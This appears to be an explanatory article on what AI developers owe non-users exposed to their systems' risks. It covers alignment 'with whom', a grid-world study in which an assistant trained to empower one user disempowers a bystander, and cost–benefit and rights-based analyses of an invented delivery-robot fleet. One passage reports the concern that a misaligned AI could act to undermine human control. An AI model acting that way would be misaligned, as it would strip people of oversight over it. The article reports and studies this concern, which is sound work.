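# Whose interests count when AI systems impose risk on people who never chose to use them

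## People at risk from AI systems they do not use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people who neither build nor use them. A self-driving car can hit a pedestrian. A facial recognition camera records whoever walks past it, and a software agent doing a task for one person can damage another person's website. *Non-users* are people exposed to a system's risks who did not choose to use it.

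Two fields bear on what AI developers owe people who do not use their systems. The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that studies when one person may expose another to a chance of harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), moral philosophers did not treat that question systematically until recently. AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to, which leaves open whose goals those are. Green (2023) points out in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* that the buyer of a self-driving car signs forms but the people it may hit do not.

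Someone can use one AI system and be a non-user of another. A customer of one delivery firm, for example, may never use its rival's robots but still meet them on the way to work or at work. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports a lawsuit by a parking attendant who alleges that a Starship Technologies robot knocked her down in the garage where she was working. Because her job required her to be there, she could not easily have followed advice to keep away from the robots.

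### What an objective is, and whom it serves

A system's *objective* is whatever its training, program or instructions direct it to pursue, including any constraints. In the narrow sense, an objective is a formula. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) defines an objective function as the mathematical specification of what a system should optimise or achieve. For a delivery robot, the formula might be minutes per delivery plus a heavy penalty for each collision, and a pedestrian has more at stake in the size of the penalty than in the delivery time.

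In the wide sense, an objective can be a document in ordinary prose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses the text in training. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses a still wider sense, in which a goal is a ranking of outcomes that an observer can often work out from what the system does. On that view, a robot that passes close to pedestrians to save ten seconds ranks saving the time above avoiding the added danger, whatever its developer wrote down.

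An AI system usually benefits its *principals*, the parties whose instructions it should follow, who in practice are developers and users. Korinek and Balwit cite a well-known definition by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, under which an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. They point out that the operator may want something that would do great harm to others.

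Some definitions of alignment include society. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among the AI agent, the user, the developer and society, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) allows that a system may conflict with the intentions of any of several groups, from its developers to society as a whole. But Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, finds that work on how AI assistants should treat people has mostly focused on the relationship between the user and the AI. Lange's own proposal adds the developer as a third party, but the duties it derives are still owed to the user.

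An AI system can satisfy both its developer and its user and still endanger everyone else. Korinek and Balwit divide alignment into three steps: the operator identifies a goal, the operator conveys it to the system, and the system turns it into the right actions. None of these steps requires anyone to consider outsiders, so all three can succeed while an outsider is harmed. They call success at these steps *direct alignment*, and contrast it with *social alignment*, which also takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. The gap between the two consists of *externalities*, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated. LaCroix similarly distinguishes "shareholders", who include users as well as companies, from the "stakeholders" who live with the effects. A system may be well aligned for one group and badly aligned for the other.

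Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, built a simulation in which this happens with no malice and no mistake about what the user needs. They placed three agents on a grid of squares with walls and boxes: a simulated user, a simulated bystander, and an assistant that could move the boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a target square, and a new target appeared whenever one of them arrived. The assistant did not know the targets. It learned to maximise the user's *empowerment*, a measure of how far a person's own actions over the next several steps determine the state of the world afterwards (formally, the mutual information between the actions and that later state). The bystander's empowerment played no part in the training. The researchers measured it anyway, and compared it with the bystander's empowerment alongside a reference assistant,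 for instance one that moved at random:

bystander's loss = empowerment with the reference assistant − empowerment with the trained assistant

The trained assistant left the bystander with less control than the reference assistant did in 27% to 96% of the computer-generated layouts, depending on the conditions. Yang and colleagues also proved that this happens whenever the trained assistant more often makes moves that help the user but harm the bystander, and the losses from those extra moves outweigh the bystander's gains elsewhere. On the same layouts, the rate varied greatly with the choice of objective, and a more capable assistant did not always do more damage. A simulated grid is much simpler than a street, the bystander never adapted to the assistant, and losing options is different from being physically injured. Still, the assistant caused these losses while doing what its designers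 trained it to do for the user.

Users can also harm other people with an AI system's help. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives the example of a small hacking group whose target runs on unfamiliar software. An aligned system might explain the architecture, interpret the logs and adapt some existing code. Each piece of help could be permissible on its own, but the target's owner, who never used the system, suffers the resulting harm.

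### How the risk reaches non-users

The most obvious way AI systems can harm people who do not use them is through physical contact or attempts to avoid it. In October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light, a bus driver braked sharply, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The people who fell had been standing inside the bus. The robot had left by the time police arrived, according to *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026).

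Other systems record people or judge them. *Food Delivery Robots In Illinois Accused Of Scanning People's Faces* (Charles, 2026) describes lawsuits in Chicago alleging that delivery robots collected facial scans without consent. No court has upheld these allegations. LaCroix's example of a system that judges people is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur. The software learns from arrest records, which measure police activity better than they measure crime, so it sends officers back to places where they have already made many arrests. The new arrests then confirm the forecast. Residents of those areas are not the software's customers, and they have the least opportunity to correct it.

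An AI agent can also act on property or records that belong to someone else or that several people share. Yang and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that breaks other people's work, without anyone intending it, by suggesting infrastructure changes to one developer. Unlike a pedestrian who can see a robot coming, those people may not know the assistant exists.

Some risks fall on whole populations, and nobody can avoid them by keeping away from AI systems or declining to use them. The most serious is so far only a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the concern that a misaligned system could itself act to undermine human control. Korinek and Balwit name slower harms that are just as widespread, such as political polarisation from recommendation software and lower wages where AI displaces workers.

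One product can put people at risk in several of these ways. A delivery robot that might knock someone over may also be filming them. Reducing one risk can increase the other, because better cameras help the robot avoid people but also record them in more detail.

### Who counts, and how much

Whether a non-user counts at all is one question, and how much weight the non-user gets against a user is another. A simple formula keeps them apart. Suppose a developer writes an objective of the form

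U + λB

where U is how well things go for the user, B is how well they go for a non-user, and λ (lambda) is the weight on the non-user's interests. Yang and colleagues mention an objective of this shape as an alternative to the one they studied. Someone whose interests appear nowhere in the formula does not count. Someone whose interests appear with λ = 0.1 does count, at a tenth of the user's rate. Korinek and Balwit describe a similar range in human motives, from people who care about others much less than about themselves to the perfect altruist, for whom λ would be 1. Small weights can add up. With nine non-users for every user and equal stakes for each person, a weight of one-ninth is enough for the non-users together to match the user.

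But a weighted sum is only one way to count people's interests. A rule that a robot must never enter a crossing against a red light protects pedestrians without assigning them any weight, because no gain to the customer can justify an exception. Korinek and Balwit allow for such rules, and regard rights as a common way for a society to settle what it agrees on while leaving other choices free.

Social alignment, as Korinek and Balwit define it, covers everyone affected, but they add that a system can be socially aligned at one scale and not at a larger one. A company's system may serve the company's workers, shareholders and suppliers at the expense of a competitor's. The largest group would include people not yet born, who cannot object, vote or sue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions their rights and welfare among the values that some writers want risk assessments to take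 more seriously. The definition of a non-user covers only persons, but a delivery robot can also run over a cat, and any moral view based on the capacity to suffer gives a reason to count the cat. Even if future people and animals count, their interests could weigh as much as a living pedestrian's or much less.

### Measuring an imposed risk

A *risk imposition* is an act or policy that raises another person's chance of harm, whether or not harm results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who throws a brick from a high building without checking whether anybody is below. Even if the brick hits no one, the thrower is open to moral criticism, though throwing it this way is different from aiming at a person. According to the encyclopedia, a probability calculation is unlikely to capture that difference. The encyclopedia also distinguishes imposed risks that the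 exposed person accepts from those they do not. Non-users can be in either position. For example, a resident who never orders from a delivery robot service may still be glad to have the robots around.

Two quantities describe how large an imposed risk is. *Individual risk* is one person's chance of a given harm in a given period, usually a year. *Expected harm* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, summed over everyone exposed:

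expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

Here p is each person's probability of harm and s is how severe the harm would be. If death is the only harm and each death counts as one, the sum is the expected number of deaths.

That sum of expected harm does not show how the risk is distributed. The encyclopedia compares exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.0, so a rule that minimises expected deaths requires endangering the one person, even though many people would think it fairer to spread the danger. If the group had ninety people instead of a hundred, expected deaths would be 0.9 either way. The rule would then rank the two options equally, although one would very probably kill a particular person and the other would give each of ninety people a 99% chance of survival.

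### An invented example: delivery robots in a city

In an invented example, a company runs a fleet of delivery robots in a city of 10 million residents. One million residents subscribe to the service, and the other 9 million are non-users. The robots give every resident a one-in-a-million chance each year of dying in a collision, which makes 10 expected deaths a year, 9 of them among non-users. Each subscriber gets a benefit worth $500 a year. The company could switch to a slower design, which would halve the risk and cost each subscriber $100 a year.

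| | Current design | Slower design |
|---|---|---|
| Each resident's yearly risk of death | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 5 |
| Of these, non-users | 9 | 4.5 |
| Yearly benefit to each subscriber | $500 | $400 |

The example also assumes a *value of a statistical life* of $13 million. Policymakers use this figure to value small reductions in many people's risk of death, expressed per death avoided. It does not measure what a particular person's life is worth. If each of a million people would pay $13 to eliminate a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

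Nobody can say in January which residents the robots will kill that year. Philosophers and economists call people *statistical victims* when a policy will almost certainly harm them but no one can identify them in advance. If the deaths are independent, the chance that the robots kill no non-users in a year is about 1 in 8,000. The company can therefore be practically certain that it will kill someone who never subscribed, even though any given resident will almost certainly survive the robots.

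This calculation assumes that the risk is spread evenly. If the robots endangered only the 10,000 people who live along the busiest routes, and did so equally, each would face a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, though the expected number of deaths would still be 10.

In a variant of the example, the robots replace delivery vans that killed 20 residents a year. The robots still kill 10 a year, so the city expects 10 fewer deaths. If the van deaths were spread evenly across the population, every resident's yearly risk of death from deliveries falls from two in a million to one in a million. But they may not have been, because vans keep mostly to the road. Delivery robots often use the pavement, so a resident who walks everywhere could face more danger than before even though total deaths halve. The people the robots kill also need not be people the vans would have killed.

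## Comparing total benefits with total harm

One way to judge a risky system is to add up all the good and harm it might do to everyone, then compare the result with the alternatives. This is the test used in *utilitarianism*, the moral view that the right act or policy is the one that produces the most well-being overall. It gives the well-being of non-users exactly the same weight as that of users. A utilitarian would therefore welcome the switch from delivery vans to robots, other things being equal, even if it killed some people who would have been safe from the vans.

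Nobody knows beforehand exactly what will happen, so the sum has to include probabilities. For each option, an analyst lists the possible outcomes, estimates how probable each one is, and works out how good or bad it would be for everyone together:

expected value = (p₁ × v₁) + (p₂ × v₂) + … + (pₙ × vₙ)

For each option, the analyst takes every possible outcome and multiplies its probability by everyone's total gains minus everyone's total losses if it happens. The sum of these products is the option's expected value, and the analyst recommends the option with the highest expected value.

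A utilitarian could instead judge a decision by its actual outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy transport. If the people in charge don't reinforce it and the bridge happens to hold, this "actualist" version implies that they decided correctly, which few people would accept. This version also gives a developer no guidance until the outcome is known.

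### Putting a price on a small risk

Comparing deaths with delivery times requires a common unit. *Cost–benefit analysis*, the form of this test that governments use, converts every effect into money, using the value of a statistical life for deaths. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives this value as $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central estimate as $14.1 million. The $13 million in the delivery robot example is slightly lower than both.

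Economists derive such figures from what people give up for safety or demand in return for danger. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) mentions job choices and consumer purchases as decisions in which safety matters. In one illustration, employers must pay lumberjacks an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them. A thousand lumberjacks together receive $1 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. Economists also use surveys. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), people say they would pay an average of $100 each to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, which implies a value of $10 million.

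*The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post, quotes the lumberjack illustration and rejects it. The blogger, persuaded by the economist Peter Dorman, sees no evidence that workers demand higher wages for deadlier jobs. If that is right, wages are a poor guide to how much people value their safety. A worker with few alternatives may take a dangerous job at ordinary pay, and an economist who treated the wage as the price of the risk would conclude that the worker hardly minded the danger.

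Even accurate wage studies would describe people who had some choice about their risks. A lumberjack can ask for more money before taking the job, but a robot company doesn't negotiate with the pedestrians it puts at risk. If it did, they might ask for much more than $13 to accept that risk.

Officials also disagree about the evidence. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the value of a statistical life. It said that the supporting evidence had weaknesses and that the guidance made the agency appear to be inflating benefits to justify the rules it wanted.

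### The sum for the delivery robots

In the invented city, the analyst multiplies the yearly benefit by a million subscribers and subtracts $13 million for each expected death:

| | Current design | Slower design |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to subscribers | $500 million | $400 million |
| Expected deaths, at $13 million each | $130 million | $65 million |
| Net benefit per year | $370 million | $335 million |

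The slower, safer design would cost subscribers $100 million a year and prevent five expected deaths. The analyst values each life saved at $13 million, or $65 million in total. The safer design's cost therefore exceeds its benefit by $35 million, so the company should reject it and keep the current one.

Using the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million for the value of a statistical life, instead of $13 million, would not change the ranking, because the slower design ranks higher only if that value is above $20 million. Other changes could reverse the ranking more easily. The slower design would rank higher if slowing the robots cost less than $65 per subscriber, or if it prevented more than $35 million a year in injuries, which the table leaves out. And if the current robots' true risk were 1.6 in a million instead of 1 in a million, halving it would save eight lives, worth $104 million,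 for the same $100 million. A company that modestly underestimates its robots' risk can therefore choose the wrong design by its own test.

### Why everyone counts equally

The table gives a non-user's death the same $13 million as a subscriber's. The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for this equality in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagines someone choosing between two ways of organising a society of n people without knowing which person they will be. The chooser assumes a 1/n chance of being each person, with that person's circumstances and tastes. A rational chooser would maximise expected *utility*, a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. Since every position is equally likely, they would pick the arrangement with the higher average utility. In a city with a fixed population, that arrangement also has the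 higher total.

Someone with an equal chance of being any resident of the robot city has a one-in-ten chance of being a subscriber. If we treat dollars as a measure of utility, the current design is worth $37 a year to that person ($50 − $13), and the slower design is worth $33.50 ($40 − $6.50). These are the totals in the table divided by 10 million.

Harsanyi calls a preference formed in this way a moral preference, and contrasts it with a personal preference, which may give extra weight to the person's own interests and those of close associates. On this view, a developer that gives non-users less weight than customers is acting on a personal preference, even if this is common in business. Which robot the company builds can depend on how it weighs non-users. Suppose the slower design cost each subscriber $50 a year, or $50 million in total, and prevented deaths worth $65 million, of which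 $58.5 million would be among non-users. A company that counted everyone equally would adopt the design, but one that gave non-users' deaths less than about 74% of the weight of subscribers' deaths would not.

Harsanyi leaves some room for partiality. People value freedom from overly demanding moral duties, so a society with a more relaxed moral code might have higher average utility. A developer could similarly argue that everyone is better off when companies concentrate on their own customers. But "everyone" has to include non-users, and the argument is more convincing for decisions about which features to build than for decisions about how many pedestrian deaths to accept.

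A second argument of Harsanyi's needs no uncertainty about identity. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with two people, Ann and Bob, who each want a piece of fruit. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both of them the fruit they want and tails gives it to neither. In the other, heads gives only Ann what she wants and tails gives only Bob what he wants. Ann has a 50% chance either way, and so does Bob. If two prospects that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, then the tosses are equally good. Writing V for the moral value of an outcome, and assuming that moral value follows the expected-value formula,

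½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(Ann only) + ½V(Bob only)

If V(neither) is set at zero, then V(both) = V(Ann only) + V(Bob only), so the value of benefiting both people is the sum of the values of benefiting each alone. If it also makes no moral difference which person has which level of well-being, then Ann's and Bob's benefits are valued on the same scale.

Someone who cares about equality can reject the first step. One toss guarantees that Ann and Bob end up equal and the other guarantees that they end up unequal, so the tosses might not be equally good even though each person's chances are the same in both. Mongin and Pivato (2018) instead emphasise that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend well to the framework most economists now treat as standard, in which people bring their own probability estimates to a decision. For example, a company and a pedestrian may disagree about how dangerous a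 robot is, and then no single set of chances describes what each of them faces.

### The Hand formula

American negligence law contains a close relative of this test. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) concerned a barge, the *Anna C*, that broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with its cargo of flour. Two men sent to check the barge's lines had secured them badly. But the barge's own attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and if he had been aboard he could have found the damage and called on nearby tugs, which had pumps. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty to take precautions depends on the probability of an accident (P), the seriousness of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

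B < P × L

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and allowed the owner to recover only two-thirds of the damage from the sinking. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He wrote that the attendant must be able to go ashore at times, and did not decide whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

Feldman and Kim report in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that writers on law and economics treat the opinion as the first use of cost–benefit analysis to determine negligence, although Hand's own test differs somewhat from the modern one. Modern versions usually compare the cost of an extra precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Using the slower robots would cost $100 million and prevent an expected loss of $65 million, so the company would not be negligent in rejecting them, even though it expects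 five more people to die each year as a result. If using them cost $50 million, rejecting them would be negligent. Some liability rules would make the company pay for the deaths in either case.

### Who gains and who dies

A single total does not show how benefits and deaths are divided between the two groups. With the current design, subscribers receive $500 million in benefits and suffer deaths valued at $13 million. Non-users receive nothing and suffer deaths valued at $117 million. The subscribers could pay every non-user $13 a year and still be $370 each better off, but the test does not require them to pay anything. The total would also be the same if the robots' entire risk fell on the 10,000 people along the busiest routes.

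Defenders of cost–benefit analysis have a partial answer to the case of the busy routes. The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay to avoid very small risks. Someone facing a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 might want far more than a thousand times $13 to accept it, and an analyst could use a higher figure for that group. But an analyst who counts each death as one can't make this adjustment, and would still favour giving one person a 0.9 chance of death over giving a hundred people a 0.01 chance each.

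Harsanyi's argument supports even that result. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 101 people involved would have about a 0.89% chance of dying if the danger fell on the one person, and about a 0.99% chance if it fell on the hundred. Not knowing which person they were, they would choose to endanger the one. But the one person does know, and can point out that nobody else faces anything close to a 90% chance of death. How much that reply matters depends on whether the hundred smaller complaints on the other side can legitimately be added together, which contractualists deny.

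Maximizing expected value also rules out special caution about disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty will. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so someone who counts all deaths equally must prefer the risk of fifty deaths. This kind of choice could arise with a fleet of robots running the same software, because one faulty update might cause many deaths on the same day. A utilitarian can count the extra harms of a disaster, such as overwhelmed hospitals and a frightened city. Someone who still wants more caution must give up expected value, but not necessarily utilitarianism. The encyclopedia notes that utilitarianism, in a wide sense, is compatible with other ways of evaluating uncertain outcomes.

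### Rich and poor, better and worse off

Measuring benefits by what people will pay is unfair in a different way. An extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so poor people tend to offer fewer dollars for the same improvement. If residents of a poor district would each pay $5 to remove the robots' risk, and residents of a rich district would each pay $25, an analyst who used those figures would send the robots through the poor district.

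Using one value of a statistical life for everyone avoids that result. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, a US federal guidance document, partly does this. It says the value should not vary by age but does not tell agencies which figure to use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. However, a single value for deaths does not change the dollars that deaths are weighed against, which in the example belong to subscribers.

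*Equity weights* adjust those dollars as well. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, recommends multiplying each person's gains and losses by a weight that depends on income:

weight = (median income ÷ person's income)^ε

The exponent ε (epsilon) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises, and recent estimates range from 1.2 to 2.0. With ε at 1.6, Acland calculates a weight of about 2.5 for a household at the 25th percentile of income and about 0.5 for one at the 75th. The formula gives very large weights to the very poor, so Acland caps them at 5. Acland also sets a minimum of 0.2 for the rich, and acknowledges that both limits are arbitrary.

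Equity weights can change which robot design has the larger net benefit. If every subscriber's household were at the 75th percentile, each subscriber dollar would count as 50 cents. With each death still valued at $13 million, the current design would be worth $250 million − $130 million = $120 million, and the slower design $200 million − $65 million = $135 million. But the weights favour poor people, whether or not they use the robots. If most subscribers were poor people who could not easily get to the shops, the weights would strengthen the case for the current design.

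Blomquist's *Advice on Guidance* argues that analysts should base their main estimate on ordinary market values and show separately how a policy affects different groups, so that decision-makers can balance the two themselves. The Biden administration's 2023 revision of Circular A-4 included guidance on how to weight effects on different groups, but the government rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records.

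Extra weight can also go to people whose lives are going badly for reasons other than income. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem need not be amounts of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this by making utility the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a combined utility of about 4.5, while one person with ten units and another with none have about 3.2. The equal distribution therefore counts as better, even though total well-being is the same. This view, *prioritarianism*, still adds up people's utilities, but it gives more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is.

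If people killed by robots are among the worst off, because they lose most of their lives, a prioritarian may value each death at more than $13 million. Increasing the figure by 54% would be enough to make the slower design the better choice. But the $13 million comes from people's own choices about risk, and may already reflect how strongly they want to avoid the worst outcome. A prioritarian who increases it needs a reason to be more cautious on people's behalf than those people are for themselves.

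Giving the worst off absolute priority would be a much bigger step. Harsanyi attributes that position to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed it for a society's basic institutions. He tests it on two patients with pneumonia when there is only one dose of an antibiotic. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under absolute priority, the second patient gets the dose, which Harsanyi thinks is plainly wrong. He adds that a person who always guarded against the worst possible outcome could never cross a street. The same rule would forbid deliveries by either robot or van. It would also give no reason to prefer one robot design over the other, because the worst outcome under either is that someone dies.

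### What it costs not to add

Money spent on one safety measure is not available for another, which is a reason to put lives and money into the same sum even though many people dislike doing so. Suppose the city could prevent one death for every $5 million it spent on safer road crossings. The $100 million that slower robots would cost could then be used to save twenty people at crossings instead of five near robots, so insisting on slower robots would lead to fifteen more deaths. This argument works only if someone spends the money on crossings. If the company just keeps the current design, each subscriber keeps $100 worth of convenience and the crossings get no safer.

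Comparing totals also helps to justify safety measures whose benefit to each person is small. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimated that federal vehicle safety standards cost over $1 trillion between 1968 and 2019 and produced benefits worth $17.3 trillion, including the quality of life preserved by preventing injuries. Every car buyer pays for these standards, although most will never have a crash in which a particular piece of equipment saves their life.

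If the costs of a rule have a dollar figure and the deaths it prevents have none, the deaths count for nothing unless officials weigh them separately. For decades the EPA valued each life saved by cleaner air at roughly $11.7 million. In January 2026 it stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone and looked only at what the standards cost companies, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* criticises the change because lives saved and illnesses avoided are the most valuable benefits of health and safety rules. A robot company similarly leaves out deaths if it tracks revenue and delivery times but not the pedestrians its robots may kill.

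## A right not to be put at risk

Adding up gains and losses allows a company to offset a stranger's death with other people's convenience. Theories of moral rights reject this offsetting because they hold that each person has claims on others that a larger total benefit cannot simply override, and the claim not to be killed is among the strongest. But the robot company exposes each non-user to a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death without setting out to kill anyone, and it isn't obvious that imposing this risk violates the same right that killing someone would.

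### How small a risk violates a right?

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked how small the probability of a rights-violating harm can be before imposing the risk no longer violates a right. On the strictest answer, any probability is enough to violate a right, but then hardly anyone could do anything, which philosophers call the *paralysis problem*. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, uses the example of driving through a town where other people live, and concludes that such a strict right would make human society impossible. In the invented city, it would forbid the delivery robots, the vans they might replace, and a courier on a bicycle.

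The obvious alternative is a threshold. Nozick considers one based on expected harm, under which an action violates a person's right if the probability of harming that person times the severity of the harm reaches a fixed value. A natural choice for that value is the smallest harm that would violate a right if it were certain. But in the natural-rights tradition, even stealing a penny violates a right. If a death counts as $13 million, a 1 in 1.3 billion chance of death is an expected harm of one cent, which would meet the threshold. The robots' risk is 1,300 times that, and making toast might come close to the threshold. A higher threshold would permit more, but the tradition has no principle for choosing one.

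Nozick thought that if a theory starts from the probability of harm, any cut-off between 0 and 1 might seem arbitrary. A theory could instead start from other facts about an action, and might then forbid one act while permitting another with higher expected harm. He knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind. Later writers have tried to develop one based on fairness and reciprocity.

### People who are never hurt

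The robots will kill about nine of the 9 million non-users this year. Those who come to no harm at all will have borne a *pure risk*, a risk that never turns into harm. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) credits the term to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. If pure risks can wrong people, millions of residents may have a complaint against the company before anyone dies. Otherwise, the company wrongs only the people its robots hurt.

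Smith illustrates pure risk with Russian roulette. Someone points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the sleeper never finds out. Yet no amount of enjoyment could justify the act, a passer-by could have used force to stop it, and a court could fairly punish it. These are the usual signs that an act infringes somebody's rights, and fear can't explain the wrong here because the sleeper felt none.

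Perhaps the risk was itself a harm. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, describes Claire Finkelstein's distinction between an *outcome-harm*, such as an injury, and a *risk-harm*, which a person suffers just by being in danger. In an example adapted from Finkelstein, an airline lets a full plane take off with a technical defect. The passengers seem already worse off than they would be on a sound plane, even if they land safely. Whether they are depends on what counts as harm. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, note that a popular definition of harm is a setback to a person's interests, and that some critics find "interests" no clearer than "harm". On that definition, the robots harm everyone on the streets if residents have an interest in safety itself, but only the few who are hit if their interest is just in not being hit.

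Stephen Perry argued that risks are not harms. In Steigleder's version of the argument, a toxin in workplace air makes about 25% of the exposed men ill. Perhaps a quarter of them have a trait that makes them vulnerable and the rest are in no danger. The 25% would then describe the group and our ignorance about its members, but not anything that happens to each man. The robots' one-in-a-million figure could be misleading in the same way about a resident who never leaves home. Perry later accepted that this picture was too simple. A toxin might instead make every man's body more prone to illness, and then each of them is worse off. Even when he denied that risks are harms, Perry thought that imposing them could infringe rights, because people with an interest in not being harmed also have an interest in not being endangered.

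John Oberdiek argues that risks take away safe options. Imposing a risk is like laying a trap, which makes it unsafe to step in a certain place whether or not the person knows it. A resident chatting on the pavement while a fast robot passes behind them has lost the safe option of stepping back. Simons (2018), in the Jotwell review *The Morality of Risking*, finds this account attractive in some cases but doubts that lost options are the main problem. Suppose a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time. The surgeon has plainly endangered the patient, even though none of the patient's choices affects the danger. Simons also compares a gun that will kill a seated person only if they stay still with a device that will kill them only if they move. The device removes far more options, but the gun is much worse for someone who plans to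 stay in the chair.

Maheshwari and Nyholm focus on power. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at Google's self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. One father, whose 10-year-old son had nearly been hit, said he did not want to be the cars' "real-world mistake". Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that people in his position suffer *domination*, meaning that their safety depends on the will of someone whose power over them is not adequately checked. They compare this to the position of an enslaved person whose kind master never interferes but always could. The account explains why the residents objected to the experiment as well as to the danger. But on this account, the wrong depends more on who controls the risk than on how large it is. If an elected council could suspend the delivery robots at any time, that might end the domination without changing any resident's chance of death.

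Whether it is wrong to impose a risk may depend on the actual facts or on what a reasonable person would have assumed. In an example of Steigleder's, a man picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at someone and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so nobody was ever in danger, but Steigleder holds that the man violated a right because a reasonable person would have assumed that the gun might be loaded. Thomson held that the actual facts decide what a person ought to do, a view that Simons and Oberdiek both reject. Suppose a developer releases a robot without testing it and the robot happens to be perfectly safe. Steigleder's view implies that the developer has still wronged the people nearby, while Thomson's seems to imply that the developer acted permissibly, however carelessly. Steigleder's standard is more useful to developers because they must decide before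 they know all the facts.

### Thresholds and permissible infringements

An arbitrary threshold might still be worth having if it gave sensible verdicts, but Smith describes two kinds of case in which it doesn't. In the first, someone plays Russian roulette on a stranger with a revolver picked at random from 100,000, one of them holding a single bullet. With six chambers per gun, the chance of death is 1 in 600,000, below a threshold of 1 in 500,000. The act still seems to violate the stranger's rights, and adding more empty revolvers doesn't change that.

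The other case comes from the philosopher David McCarthy. A landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. Using the pond would give the one neighbour who shares it a 1 in 1,000 chance of dangerous exposure, while using the river would give each of a million people downstream a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold lies between those two figures, only dumping in the pond violates a right. Yet if the risks are independent, dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of dangerously exposing at least one person. The delivery robots resemble the river, with ten times as many people. If the threshold were slightly above 1 in a million, no non-user would have a complaint, even though the company can be practically certain that it will kill some of them.

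A threshold must also specify whether it applies to each delivery or to the fleet's deliveries as a whole. If the fleet makes 10 million deliveries a year, the average delivery adds only 1 in 10 trillion to each resident's risk, so a company that judged each delivery separately would never come near any plausible limit. Nozick noticed a related difficulty when different people each perform one slightly risky act. The acts together may be dangerous enough to prohibit, but banning them all would be stricter than necessary.

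McCarthy keeps the strict right but denies that infringing a right is always wrong. In an example of his that Smith reports, a person suddenly falls ill and takes a life-saving drug from someone else's stockpile because there is no time to ask. This infringes the owner's right but is permissible because the reasons for taking the drug sufficiently outweigh the burden on the owner. On this view, making toast would also be a permissible infringement. The view also handles the chemical case better, since dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million rights and dumping it in the pond infringes one.

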